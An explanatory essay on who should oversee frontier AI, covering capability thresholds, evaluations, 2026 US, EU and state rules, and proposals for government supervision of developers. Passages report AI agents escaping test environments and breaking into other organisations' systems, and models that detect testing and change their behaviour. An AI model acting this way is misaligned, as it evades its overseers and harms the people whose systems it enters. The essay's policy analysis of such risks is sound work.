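# Who should lead the oversight of frontier AI: governments, private developers, and the question of technical expertise

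## What oversight of frontier AI involves and who does it now

Oversight of frontier AI means setting limits on the most capable general-purpose AI models, measuring whether a model reaches those limits, and deciding what happens if it does. Officials, executives and scholars disagree about who should lead this work: government agencies, the companies that build the models, or private inspectors that a government would license. Much of the disagreement is about how well anyone outside the companies can judge a model's abilities, since private investors fund the models and company staff build them.

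When a company finishes a model, someone has to decide whether it is too dangerous to release. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, faced this decision in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. A bank could use such a model to find and patch holes in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to break in through the same holes. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before access widened, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By 2 June the company was expanding that group from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. No American law required Anthropic to restrict access to the model, and it did not need government approval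 to expand access.

### The terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI. The white paper's 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Developers train foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks.

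That definition leaves out narrow tools, so a program built only to design toxic molecules is not frontier AI, however deadly its output. The paper would leave such programs to more targeted rules. Because the definition uses the word "could", it covers a new model before anyone has shown the model to be dangerous, which is when many of the paper's proposed precautions would apply. To identify such models in advance, the paper suggested looking first at how much computation went into training, though it described its definition as too imprecise to write into law. Legislators adopted computing thresholds anyway. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most heavily regulated class if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California set its threshold at 10²⁶. By 2026 people generally used "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models of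 the moment and the systems built on them.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues listed helping a non-expert to make a new chemical or biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control by deception. In 2023 they wrote that no model then in use appeared to have such abilities at the level they had in mind. But in November 2026, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), a group of European campaigning organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the latest models, led by Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

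A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. A company might commit to withholding any model that can guide a person with no scientific training through making a known nerve agent. Specifying the level is the hard part. Almost any large model can answer some chemistry questions, so a threshold that mentions only the subject would cover every model or none, depending on who interprets it.

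Testers find out whether a model has reached a threshold by running an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, they might build a copy of a company's network, plant known flaws in it, and count how many the model finds and exploits without help.

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails at a task on its first try may succeed when testers let it run code, allow it a hundred attempts, or remove its training to refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to plan an attack, the tester still does not know whether it could have planned one. Developers therefore frequently give US government testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Avcıoğlu reported in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*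 (2026).

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model's dangerous capabilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, using software to watch for suspicious requests, securing the model against theft, and restricting who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Safeguards matter most before release, because misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and nobody can recall copies once they have spread.

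### Three tasks

Oversight consists of setting thresholds, measuring models against them, and deciding how to act on the results. The decision-maker can approve a general release, attach conditions, limit the model to certain customers, delay the release, or stop it.

Different bodies can do these three jobs, and in the United States a single executive order already divides them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, determines which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing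 it to other trusted partners; earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq. Under a separate clause, the order cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or advance approval.

Under this arrangement, the government sets the threshold for cyber ability and can measure models against it if the developer cooperates, but the company decides whether to release them. It is therefore only partly accurate to say that the government "leads" here. The term is just as ambiguous in the wider debate. Of two people who want governments to lead, one may want a public laboratory that tests models and publishes the results, while the other may want an official with the power to forbid a release.

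### Who holds each task at the end of 2026

Developers set most of the thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that list dangerous levels of capability and the company's planned response to each. The NSA's threshold is an exception, but it covers only cyber ability and rests on classified tests that outsiders cannot compare with the companies' own. Even the unclassified parts of the scheme were not public at first. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

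Developers also do much of the measuring, and government institutes do some by agreement with them. The main institutes are the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, known as CAISI until autumn 2026 and now as CAISSI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had held since 2024, so all five developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation was voluntary, and the centre had no permanent basis in law at the time.

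Almost everywhere, the developer decides what happens next. There are few binding powers over that decision, and the European Commission has the strongest.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattack and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). They must monitor their models once they are on the market, report serious incidents, and use outside experts to test the models.

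These duties had applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026) and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company still does not need the Office's permission to release a model. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to Soares, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Meta has not signed it and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies outside the code must show compliance another way.

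So far the Office has used only the mildest of its powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers. The Office asked more than 30 companies to explain missing summaries of their training data. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

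On 6 November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the preceding months, the companies' AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were possible. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

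It is also uncertain how far the Act reaches in such cases, as Euronews noted in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act is product law, written around models that a company places on the EU market, whereas these agents escaped during testing. Even where the Act plainly applies, its most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories of the campaigners' letter to EU leaders complained about this and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Of the three tasks, the Commission has a real share of the third but depends on the companies for most of the second.

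In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies choose their own danger thresholds, since the law sets none, and the state can penalise them for ignoring those thresholds.

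**New York's RAISE Act** will place similar duties on developers of the same size from 1 January 2027, and will give them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed a law requiring safety audits, and California has passed one setting up a process to validate AI auditors.

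On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories listed in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process.

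The Accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether a model is too dangerous to release. All three tasks therefore remain inside the company, with an outside check on part of the second. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that plaintiffs had already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

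Federal law could still change the allocation. In late October Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make many of the same principles law, including internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. In November the Democrats won both chambers. According to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*, public concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason. The administration has its own review under way. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

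## The argument that governments understood what they paid for

In most of these arrangements, officials depend on the companies to tell them what a model can do. The argument from public funding attributes this to who pays for the technology. The American government paid for nuclear weapons and large rockets, so it had its own experts on them. Private investors pay for frontier AI, and the government has few experts on it. Those who accept this argument disagree about what should follow.

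Ben Buchanan has made the historical part of this argument. He held several White House posts between 2021 and 2025, including special adviser on AI, and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he said AI was probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost wholly from private companies. He said nuclear weapons and space technology came from the government. Private firms may have done the work, but "the government's cutting the check".

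Buchanan was answering a question about what the federal government could achieve if it tried, and he was thinking more about national security than oversight. He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use commercial AI, and he asked who would be the AI equivalent of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear propulsion to the US Navy. But an agency can use a technology well without knowing when a new version is too dangerous to release.

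*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, comes closer to the question of oversight. Tantum Collins was director for technology and national security on the National Security Council until 2025. The essay lists nuclear weapons and power, space travel, stealth systems, personal computing and the internet as technologies that the US government created or heavily funded. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use, so private investors had little reason to pay for them. AI attracted paying customers early, and capital markets now fund it on a scale that once required a state. The essay argues that if a single user could one day cause a catastrophe with an AI system, officials would have to consider sweeping regulation even if it somewhat hindered innovation. They would have to decide quickly about a technology that the government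 is not inventing and about which it "knows worryingly little".

A similar account was official policy a year earlier. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits the country's security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. It then says that the recent shift in AI happened mostly outside government, and that much of the expertise behind it is in private companies. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, presented the memorandum to an audience of officers in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said three features set AI apart from earlier technologies: its speed, the uncertainty about where it was heading, and private companies' leading role in developing it.

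These statements agree, but they are not independent, because they come from one group of officials in one administration. Buchanan worked on the memorandum, Sullivan presented it, and Collins served on the council Sullivan ran.

Buchanan also has a financial interest in the subject. He advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, and discloses this in both the interview and the essay. This interest matters most for the essay's proposed "grand bargain", in which the government would help AI companies obtain electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies would help the government understand and use AI. The essay's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028 comes from Anthropic. The interest matters less for his claim about who paid for which technology, since anyone can check that against the historical record.

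### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the whole chain of reasoning. Buchanan and Collins write that the government is not inventing AI and that it knows little about AI, without quite saying that it knows little because it is not inventing it. Written out in full, the argument needs something like these steps:

1. States paid for the most dangerous technologies of the twentieth century, in particular nuclear weapons and large rockets.
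2. Paying for those technologies gave states an understanding of them.
3. Private investors, and not states, pay for frontier AI.
4. A state that does not pay for a technology has no other good way to understand it.
5. So states do not understand frontier AI as they understood nuclear weapons and rockets.
6. Nobody can oversee a technology well without understanding it.
7. So states are not at present equipped to oversee frontier AI well.

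The argument fails without its fourth step, which people tend to leave out. Even if everyone who pays for a technology comes to understand it, people who do not pay for it may understand it too. City health inspectors, for example, know a good deal about restaurant kitchens that the city did not pay for.

Two of Buchanan's own examples count against that step. He told ChinaTalk that early in the Cold War the United States built agencies almost from nothing, to put its own intelligence equipment into space and to understand what the Soviet Union was doing there. Washington had not paid for the Soviet hardware, and Moscow tried to hide it, but the Americans learned about it by spending heavily on satellites and analysts. A defender of the argument could reply that American analysts could understand Soviet rockets because American engineers were building rockets too. That is a fair reply, but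 it makes the AI case look worse, because the government has no comparable programme of its own to learn from.

His other example is the export controls of 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Private companies had developed those chips for commercial customers. By 2021, a small group of White House staff, including Buchanan, understood how much AI progress depended on computing power, and they spent the next two years getting the controls into place. The policy survived objections from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. But Buchanan says he would have liked to use a measure in 2022 that the government adopted only in 2023, related to a chip's performance relative to its area. So a few knowledgeable officials were able to write rules for a technology the state had not funded, though they got an important detail wrong the first time.

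The sixth step, that oversight requires understanding, has wider support. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that theories of governance all rely on overseers being able to independently evaluate what they oversee, but rarely state this condition. He compares six existing arrangements, from sentencing software that predicts reoffending to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Trade secrecy is the obstacle to evaluating the sentencing software, and a court could remove it by ordering disclosure. He thinks disclosure is not enough for frontier models, because some recent ones detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. He assigned the ratings in the comparison himself, and he offers the patterns he finds as hypotheses for others to test.

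### How paying can lead to knowing

Anyone who claims that paying for a technology brought governments understanding has to explain how, since payment alone teaches them nothing. Before a government signs a contract for a large rocket, for example, its staff have to specify how much the rocket must lift, how far, and how often it may fail. They cannot write a sensible specification without learning what is possible, and bidders will argue with them about it. Once work begins, government inspectors at the factory see how the parts fit together and watch the tests that go wrong. The contract can also entitle the government to the test data, including results the company would rather not share.

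If the government also runs a laboratory, its own scientists can repeat a contractor's test or try out a rival design. Security clearances let officials discuss secret work with the contractor's engineers. An engineer may also leave a government laboratory for the contractor and come back ten years later to manage the next programme, remembering failed designs that no report recorded.

All of this requires staff. An informed buyer has enough technical people of its own to specify, check and reject what a contractor delivers. A government that pays can become an informed buyer, because it can withhold the money until it gets answers. But it will learn little if it only files the contractor's reports.

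Garrett Berntsen, a former official at the State and Defense Departments, makes a related point about the U-2 spy plane in ChinaTalk's *Can AI Beat the Pentagon's Bureaucracy?*. The government paid industry to build the plane in secret and created a new organisation to interpret its photographs. Berntsen thinks that this organisation and the way the government bought the plane mattered as well as the plane itself. Without those interpreters, the president would have had pictures of Cuba in 1962 and nobody to explain them. Berntsen now works for Accenture Federal Services, which sponsored the episode and has a commercial interest in helping agencies adopt technology, though his point does not depend on anything the firm sells.

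The US government buys frontier AI today, but its position as a customer is much weaker than in the defence industry. Vivek Chilukuri made this comparison in a comment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the day after the memorandum (CNAS, 2024). The government is the ultimate client of a few large defence firms, while frontier AI companies sell mostly to other companies and to foreign governments. A rocket maker has to let in its only customer's inspectors, but an AI company with millions of customers can afford to lose a government contract.

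The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested this argument. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic's models had been the first of their kind on the military's classified networks, and by late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The Pentagon could stop buying the models, but it could not easily do without them. Other AI companies then signed deals that appear to give the military more control over how it uses their models, but the military can have that control without knowing how a model works or what it might do.

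Toh and Mullins trace this dependence to a decades-long shift towards private companies supplying the military's weapons and technology. If they are right, the government was becoming a less informed buyer long before frontier AI existed. Changes in how the state buys technology, and not only who invests in AI, would then help explain why it understood its rockets but does not understand AI.

### Three meanings of "understood"

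The word "understood" has so far gone undefined. It can mean that officials could build a technology, that they could question the people who built it, or that they knew how it would affect the world. Any one of these can be true of a government without the others.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), sociologists at Cardiff University, supplied terms for the difference between building and questioning. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they made this difference the starting point of a theory about whose advice should count in technical decisions. (Harry Collins is not the Collins of the *Foreign Affairs* essay.) Contributory expertise is the knowledge needed to build a technology oneself. In AI, an engineer has it if they can plan the training of a large model and work out why the training is going wrong.

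Interactional expertise is the knowledge needed to question builders competently without being able to build. A reader's notes on the sociologists' later book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), summarize it as "May understand, but cannot do." Suppose a company reports that its new model is poor at breaking into computer networks. An official with interactional expertise could not have trained the model, but would ask how hard the testers had tried to elicit its hacking ability, and would know which answers should cause concern.

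This standard is demanding: the notes describe a progression from novice through competence to expertise, so a week of briefings will not be enough to meet it. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper from the same research programme, objects to people invoking the term as if that were enough to earn them a say in a technical dispute. An agency would have to show that its staff can ask the right questions, which the title of evaluator would not prove.

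A government that pays for a technology may still not know how it will affect the world. Collins and Evans re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination of the sheep to pass within weeks, but on many farms the restrictions lasted for years. The farmers knew things about hill grazing that the scientists had overlooked. Britain had been paying for nuclear research for four decades by then, yet its officials misjudged what radioactive material would do on a hill farm. Collins and Evans call people like these farmers "experience-based experts" because they have technical knowledge but no certificates.

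The contrast between AI and the bomb looks less stark once these meanings are separated. Buchanan allows that private firms did much of the work on the earlier technologies. In an essay, he and Tantum Collins go further, arguing that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would not have succeeded without DuPont, General Electric, Chrysler and other companies. Private firms must therefore have held a good part of the contributory expertise in the 1940s too. If "understood" means "could build", the state knew less in the past than the argument implies.

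The argument is stronger if "understood" means "could question the builders". A government could plausibly acquire that ability as a customer that writes specifications and inspects factories, and would plausibly lack it if it neither funded nor inspected AI companies. But this version also makes the problem easier to solve, because a government could hire and train people to question developers without building a frontier model, provided that the developers let them in.

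The essay also qualifies the claim that private money made AI. Buchanan and Collins say that AI has roots in publicly funded science and still benefits from government-supported research, and that private companies scaled it up. Sullivan likewise acknowledged that the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI work in the twentieth century. Buchanan says that when outsiders urge people in the defence and intelligence agencies to take up AI, they reply that their agencies funded AI research in the 1980s. He does not think this helps them much with the models that companies release now, which is a problem for the idea that paying for a technology brings understanding of it. If he is right, the understanding that comes with funding goes out of date when the methods change, and a government has to keep paying, or keep studying, to maintain it.

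The American government has a clear advantage in testing whether an AI model could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Testers need to know which of the model's answers are correct and which steps are hard, and government laboratories have that knowledge because the government paid for the weapons. The 2024 memorandum accordingly gave the Department of Energy the lead on nuclear risk, while the Commerce Department was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models' ability to act on their own. Buchanan and Collins report that the Energy Department has since worked with CAISI and Anthropic on tests for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and that companies have praised the government's expertise in national security. Such tests require both the company's knowledge of the model and the government's knowledge of the weapon.

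### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

If governments know too little about frontier AI, one response is that they should learn before they try to lead. This is roughly what Buchanan and his former colleagues want. He told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration hired probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. The essay refers to hundreds of AI experts, many of whom had since left or lost their jobs. Buchanan thought that the government's grasp of new technology had improved during his four years there, but worried that it was now getting worse. He wanted a change in the intelligence agencies as large as the one that took them into space, though not necessarily a new agency. A year later, the commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), on Federal News Network, still called for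 rebuilding the government's expertise.

The other response is that whoever has the expertise should lead. If ignorance disqualifies an overseer, the companies seem the natural choice to set the thresholds and judge the results, because they know the most about their models. Buchanan and Collins do not hold this view, but they write that AI executives might be reluctant to work more closely with a government they regard as technically ignorant and slow, after doing so well without it. They answer that cooperation has usually benefited both sides, as when Ford built B-24 bombers for the government during the Second World War. That may persuade an executive to cooperate, but it does not settle who should decide when the two sides disagree about a model.

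Chilukuri took a middle position, arguing that because AI resembles neither the Manhattan Project nor the defence industry, government and companies need a new way to govern it together and share information.

The same premise can support all of these because it is only about where the knowledge is now, not how fast officials could acquire it. Someone who thinks a few hundred good recruits could learn to question developers within a year or two will want governments to hire them. Those who think the models change faster than any agency can learn will be more inclined to leave the judgement with the companies, at least for now.

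The premise also does not give those who know the most the right to decide. Collins and Evans wanted their theory to separate expertise from political rights in technical decisions. A structural engineer knows better than a planning committee whether a tower will stand up, but the engineer's firm does not get to decide whether the town should have one. The firm's fee may also depend on the answer, which is a reason to have someone else check the calculations. But having the authority to decide does not give the committee engineering knowledge. Collins and Evans point out that political decisions usually have to be made before scientists agree, so officials must choose whom to treat as an expert before anyone can know who was right.

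Buchanan and Collins themselves want AI to develop as the American railways did in the nineteenth century, not under strict state control as nuclear weapons did. Private companies did most of the planning and construction of the railways, while the government organised permits and set safety rules for things like air brakes and the coupling of cars. This example fits badly with the idea that a state understands only what it pays for. Congress gave land to some lines, but Buchanan still uses the railway as an example of a revolution that came from private firms, and the government learned enough about it to make it safer.

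But Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers on trains until 1893, more than sixty years after the first American passenger lines opened. By then, accidents had killed and maimed large numbers of railway workers. Buchanan and Collins expect officials to have exceptionally little time to make the hard decisions about AI.

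## The case for government supervision of developers

Many of those who want governments to lead the oversight of frontier AI would use the law to get officials into the companies. The officials would have a right to see what a company knows about its models and the power to act on it, much as bank examiners do with banks. A government that orders a rocket gets its inspectors into the factory through the contract. If access by law works, a government can also come to understand a technology it did not pay for.

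### Why governments

The economic argument is that a developer keeps the profit from an early release if nothing goes wrong, but bears only part of the damage if there is a disaster. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, other people would bear most of the damage even if the developer lost everything it owned. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that as models become more expensive to build, companies have strong incentives to release them widely to recover the investment, even without adequate safeguards. Executives would also be at risk in an epidemic, so they have reasons to be careful, but probably not as careful as everyone else would want.

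The threat of lawsuits could narrow this gap. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) suggest that if government testers published evidence that a model's catastrophic risks well outweighed its uses, its developer would face liability that might bankrupt even the largest companies. But a bankrupt company could not pay for the remaining damage. Anderljung and his co-author thought that holding developers liable for reckless releases would probably require new legislation.

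Governments also have an authority that companies lack, because voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk but have no say over a company's safety team. Zelikow and his co-authors, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, think democratic governments should weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and that even expert testers should only inform that decision.

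A government can also compel an unwilling company to cooperate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories accept outside supervision by contract while legislators write the law, but acknowledges that contracts are weak. A laboratory told to stop years of work can withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract does not reach. A company can also leave a country to escape its laws, but it may then lose its customers there.

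The argument that governments have secret knowledge is strongest for weapons and foreign adversaries. An intelligence service might learn that a hostile state is training a model on data from its own military laboratories. Zelikow and colleagues write that AI companies lack this kind of intelligence and have little commercial reason to study models they will never sell. The essay suggests that governments and companies may have to build models designed to do terrible harm, to learn how to recognise and counter them. It also gives government the job of assessing whether a highly capable model could escape human control. Classified information probably helps less with that, since the developer knows the most about how its own model behaves.

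The same essay warns governments not to become "helplessly dependent" on private firms. If a company reports that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, officials with no testers of their own cannot check the claim. They must be able to judge whether the company tested its model well, even if they do not repeat every test.

The essay makes a stronger case for government knowledge than for government control. It says public institutions have no prospect of matching the companies' money, staff and experience, so companies can be expected to do most of the work on threats. It also says the body assessing threats should not be the industry's regulator, because that body would span several allied countries and regulation is a national responsibility.

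### How supervision works

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Peter Wills proposes a system of supervision. Supervisors would have both strong powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it.

Government supervision would begin with a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its work, its safety measures and its test results. If something in a report worried the supervisors, they could ask for the documents behind it, interview employees at any level, or sit in on internal meetings, all without opening a formal investigation.

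Supervisors learn most when the same people follow the same company for a long time. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams like these spend much of their time reading the bank's reports and checking that it manages its risks properly, and they examine the underlying data when an answer seems inadequate. They learn who makes the decisions and what the bank looks like when nothing is wrong. So few companies build frontier models that a government could afford a similar team for each.

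Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is much better than the last one at writing malicious software. The supervisors might start by telling the company informally about better safeguards in use elsewhere. If the company did too little, they could require changes to the model or delay the release. In an extreme case, they could revoke its licence. A company that has been open with them can expect gentler treatment, which gives it a reason to volunteer information.

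In an emergency, the supervisors would already know the company and have the powers they needed. The European Commission learned from the press about some of the AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026. Supervisors who attended the companies' internal meetings would probably have heard sooner. Wills also expects supervisors to find out about abilities that a company has discovered but not announced.

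Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules because the technology changes quickly and its worst risks are still speculative. A rule written in 2023 about what chatbots may tell their users would have been little help with AI agents. Officials who know less than the companies are also likely to write rules that a company can satisfy on paper without serving their purpose. Supervisors can watch a possible danger without restricting anyone, and tighten their demands if it becomes real. Wills notes that governments already supervise aviation and medicines, where companies also know more than the state.

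A regulator could also address companies' far greater technical expertise by making them prove that their riskiest models are safe enough, as Anderljung and his co-author propose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could work up to this. Companies would first notify it of planned training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval before they start. A supervisor could use all of these measures, but someone in government would still have to judge the companies' evidence.

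Wills thinks supervisors would acquire the expertise they need on the job. They would read the test results and hear the engineers argue about them, and could do so for years before the government had to write detailed rules. This would give them interactional expertise, the ability to question the builders. But they need a good deal of knowledge to begin with, because someone who cannot follow the engineers' argument will learn little from hearing it. Wills accepts that agencies would have to compete with the companies for staff, but he hopes that the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will partly make up for lower pay.

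No government has yet supervised an AI developer in this way, so the evidence comes from other industries and is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors knew individual banks well, but critics later said they had missed the dangers created by links between banks. *Who Can Say No?* adds that the comparison with banks does not hold across national borders, and that existing forms of oversight developed around risks that people could describe in advance and whose harm they could mostly undo.

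### The circular problem

Supervisors also have to find out which models exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how two state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules treat models that a company uses only internally. Such models often have fewer safeguards than the versions on sale, and the company may let them change its code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers never see these models, so a regulator learns about them only from the company.

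A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, demands information about it, and then checks whether the company is complying. With an internal model, the regulator may be unable to complete the first step. Whether the law covers the model may depend on how much computing power went into training it, what it can do, and how the company uses it. The regulator needs those facts to show that the law applies, but it cannot demand them until it has done so.

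Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the Department of Energy could demand code, training data and the model itself from any developer the bill covers, but it would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on releasing a model without complying would apply only once the model left the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the bill, without the government finding out.

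New York's RAISE Act partly solves this by making large developers register with the state, but the register will list companies, not their internal models. In both New York and California, companies must send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them. Both laws also require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the firm, but neither defines "extensively". In the EU, companies must provide their most detailed reports on a model only when they put it on the market.

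Oversight is hardest when nobody knows that a company is building frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to build them, so the difficulty there is knowing which internal models to ask about. Supervisors would help with this because they could look around the company without knowing beforehand what they would find. Supervision also fits the recommendation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the law cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses.

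The law still needs a test for which companies to supervise. A threshold based on computing power would miss a developer who built a dangerous model with less. Kwon and Casper consider tests based on what a model does inside the company, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems. These tests would track the danger more closely, but the regulator would again depend on the company to report the facts.

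### Who wants binding rules

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for binding rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called on Congress to pass mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. He asked for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. The rules would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories and not to start-ups. Lehane also wrote that these laboratories largely set their own rules at present, an arrangement he called "private governance" and one that has benefited OpenAI.

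In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed less than Wills does. It named CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as the main federal body for frontier safety. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, CAISI would test models and recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Supervisors would face the same difficulty, but they could at least start by asking for the results of the company's own tests.

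Anthropic has proposed letting the government halt a model in narrow circumstances. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company gave to members of Congress. Outside evaluators would review each large developer and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws.

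The proposals in Congress go further. In July the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the FRONTIER Act let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. By 4 December the bill had been revised and two rival bills had appeared, and all three would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Both the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to private bodies.

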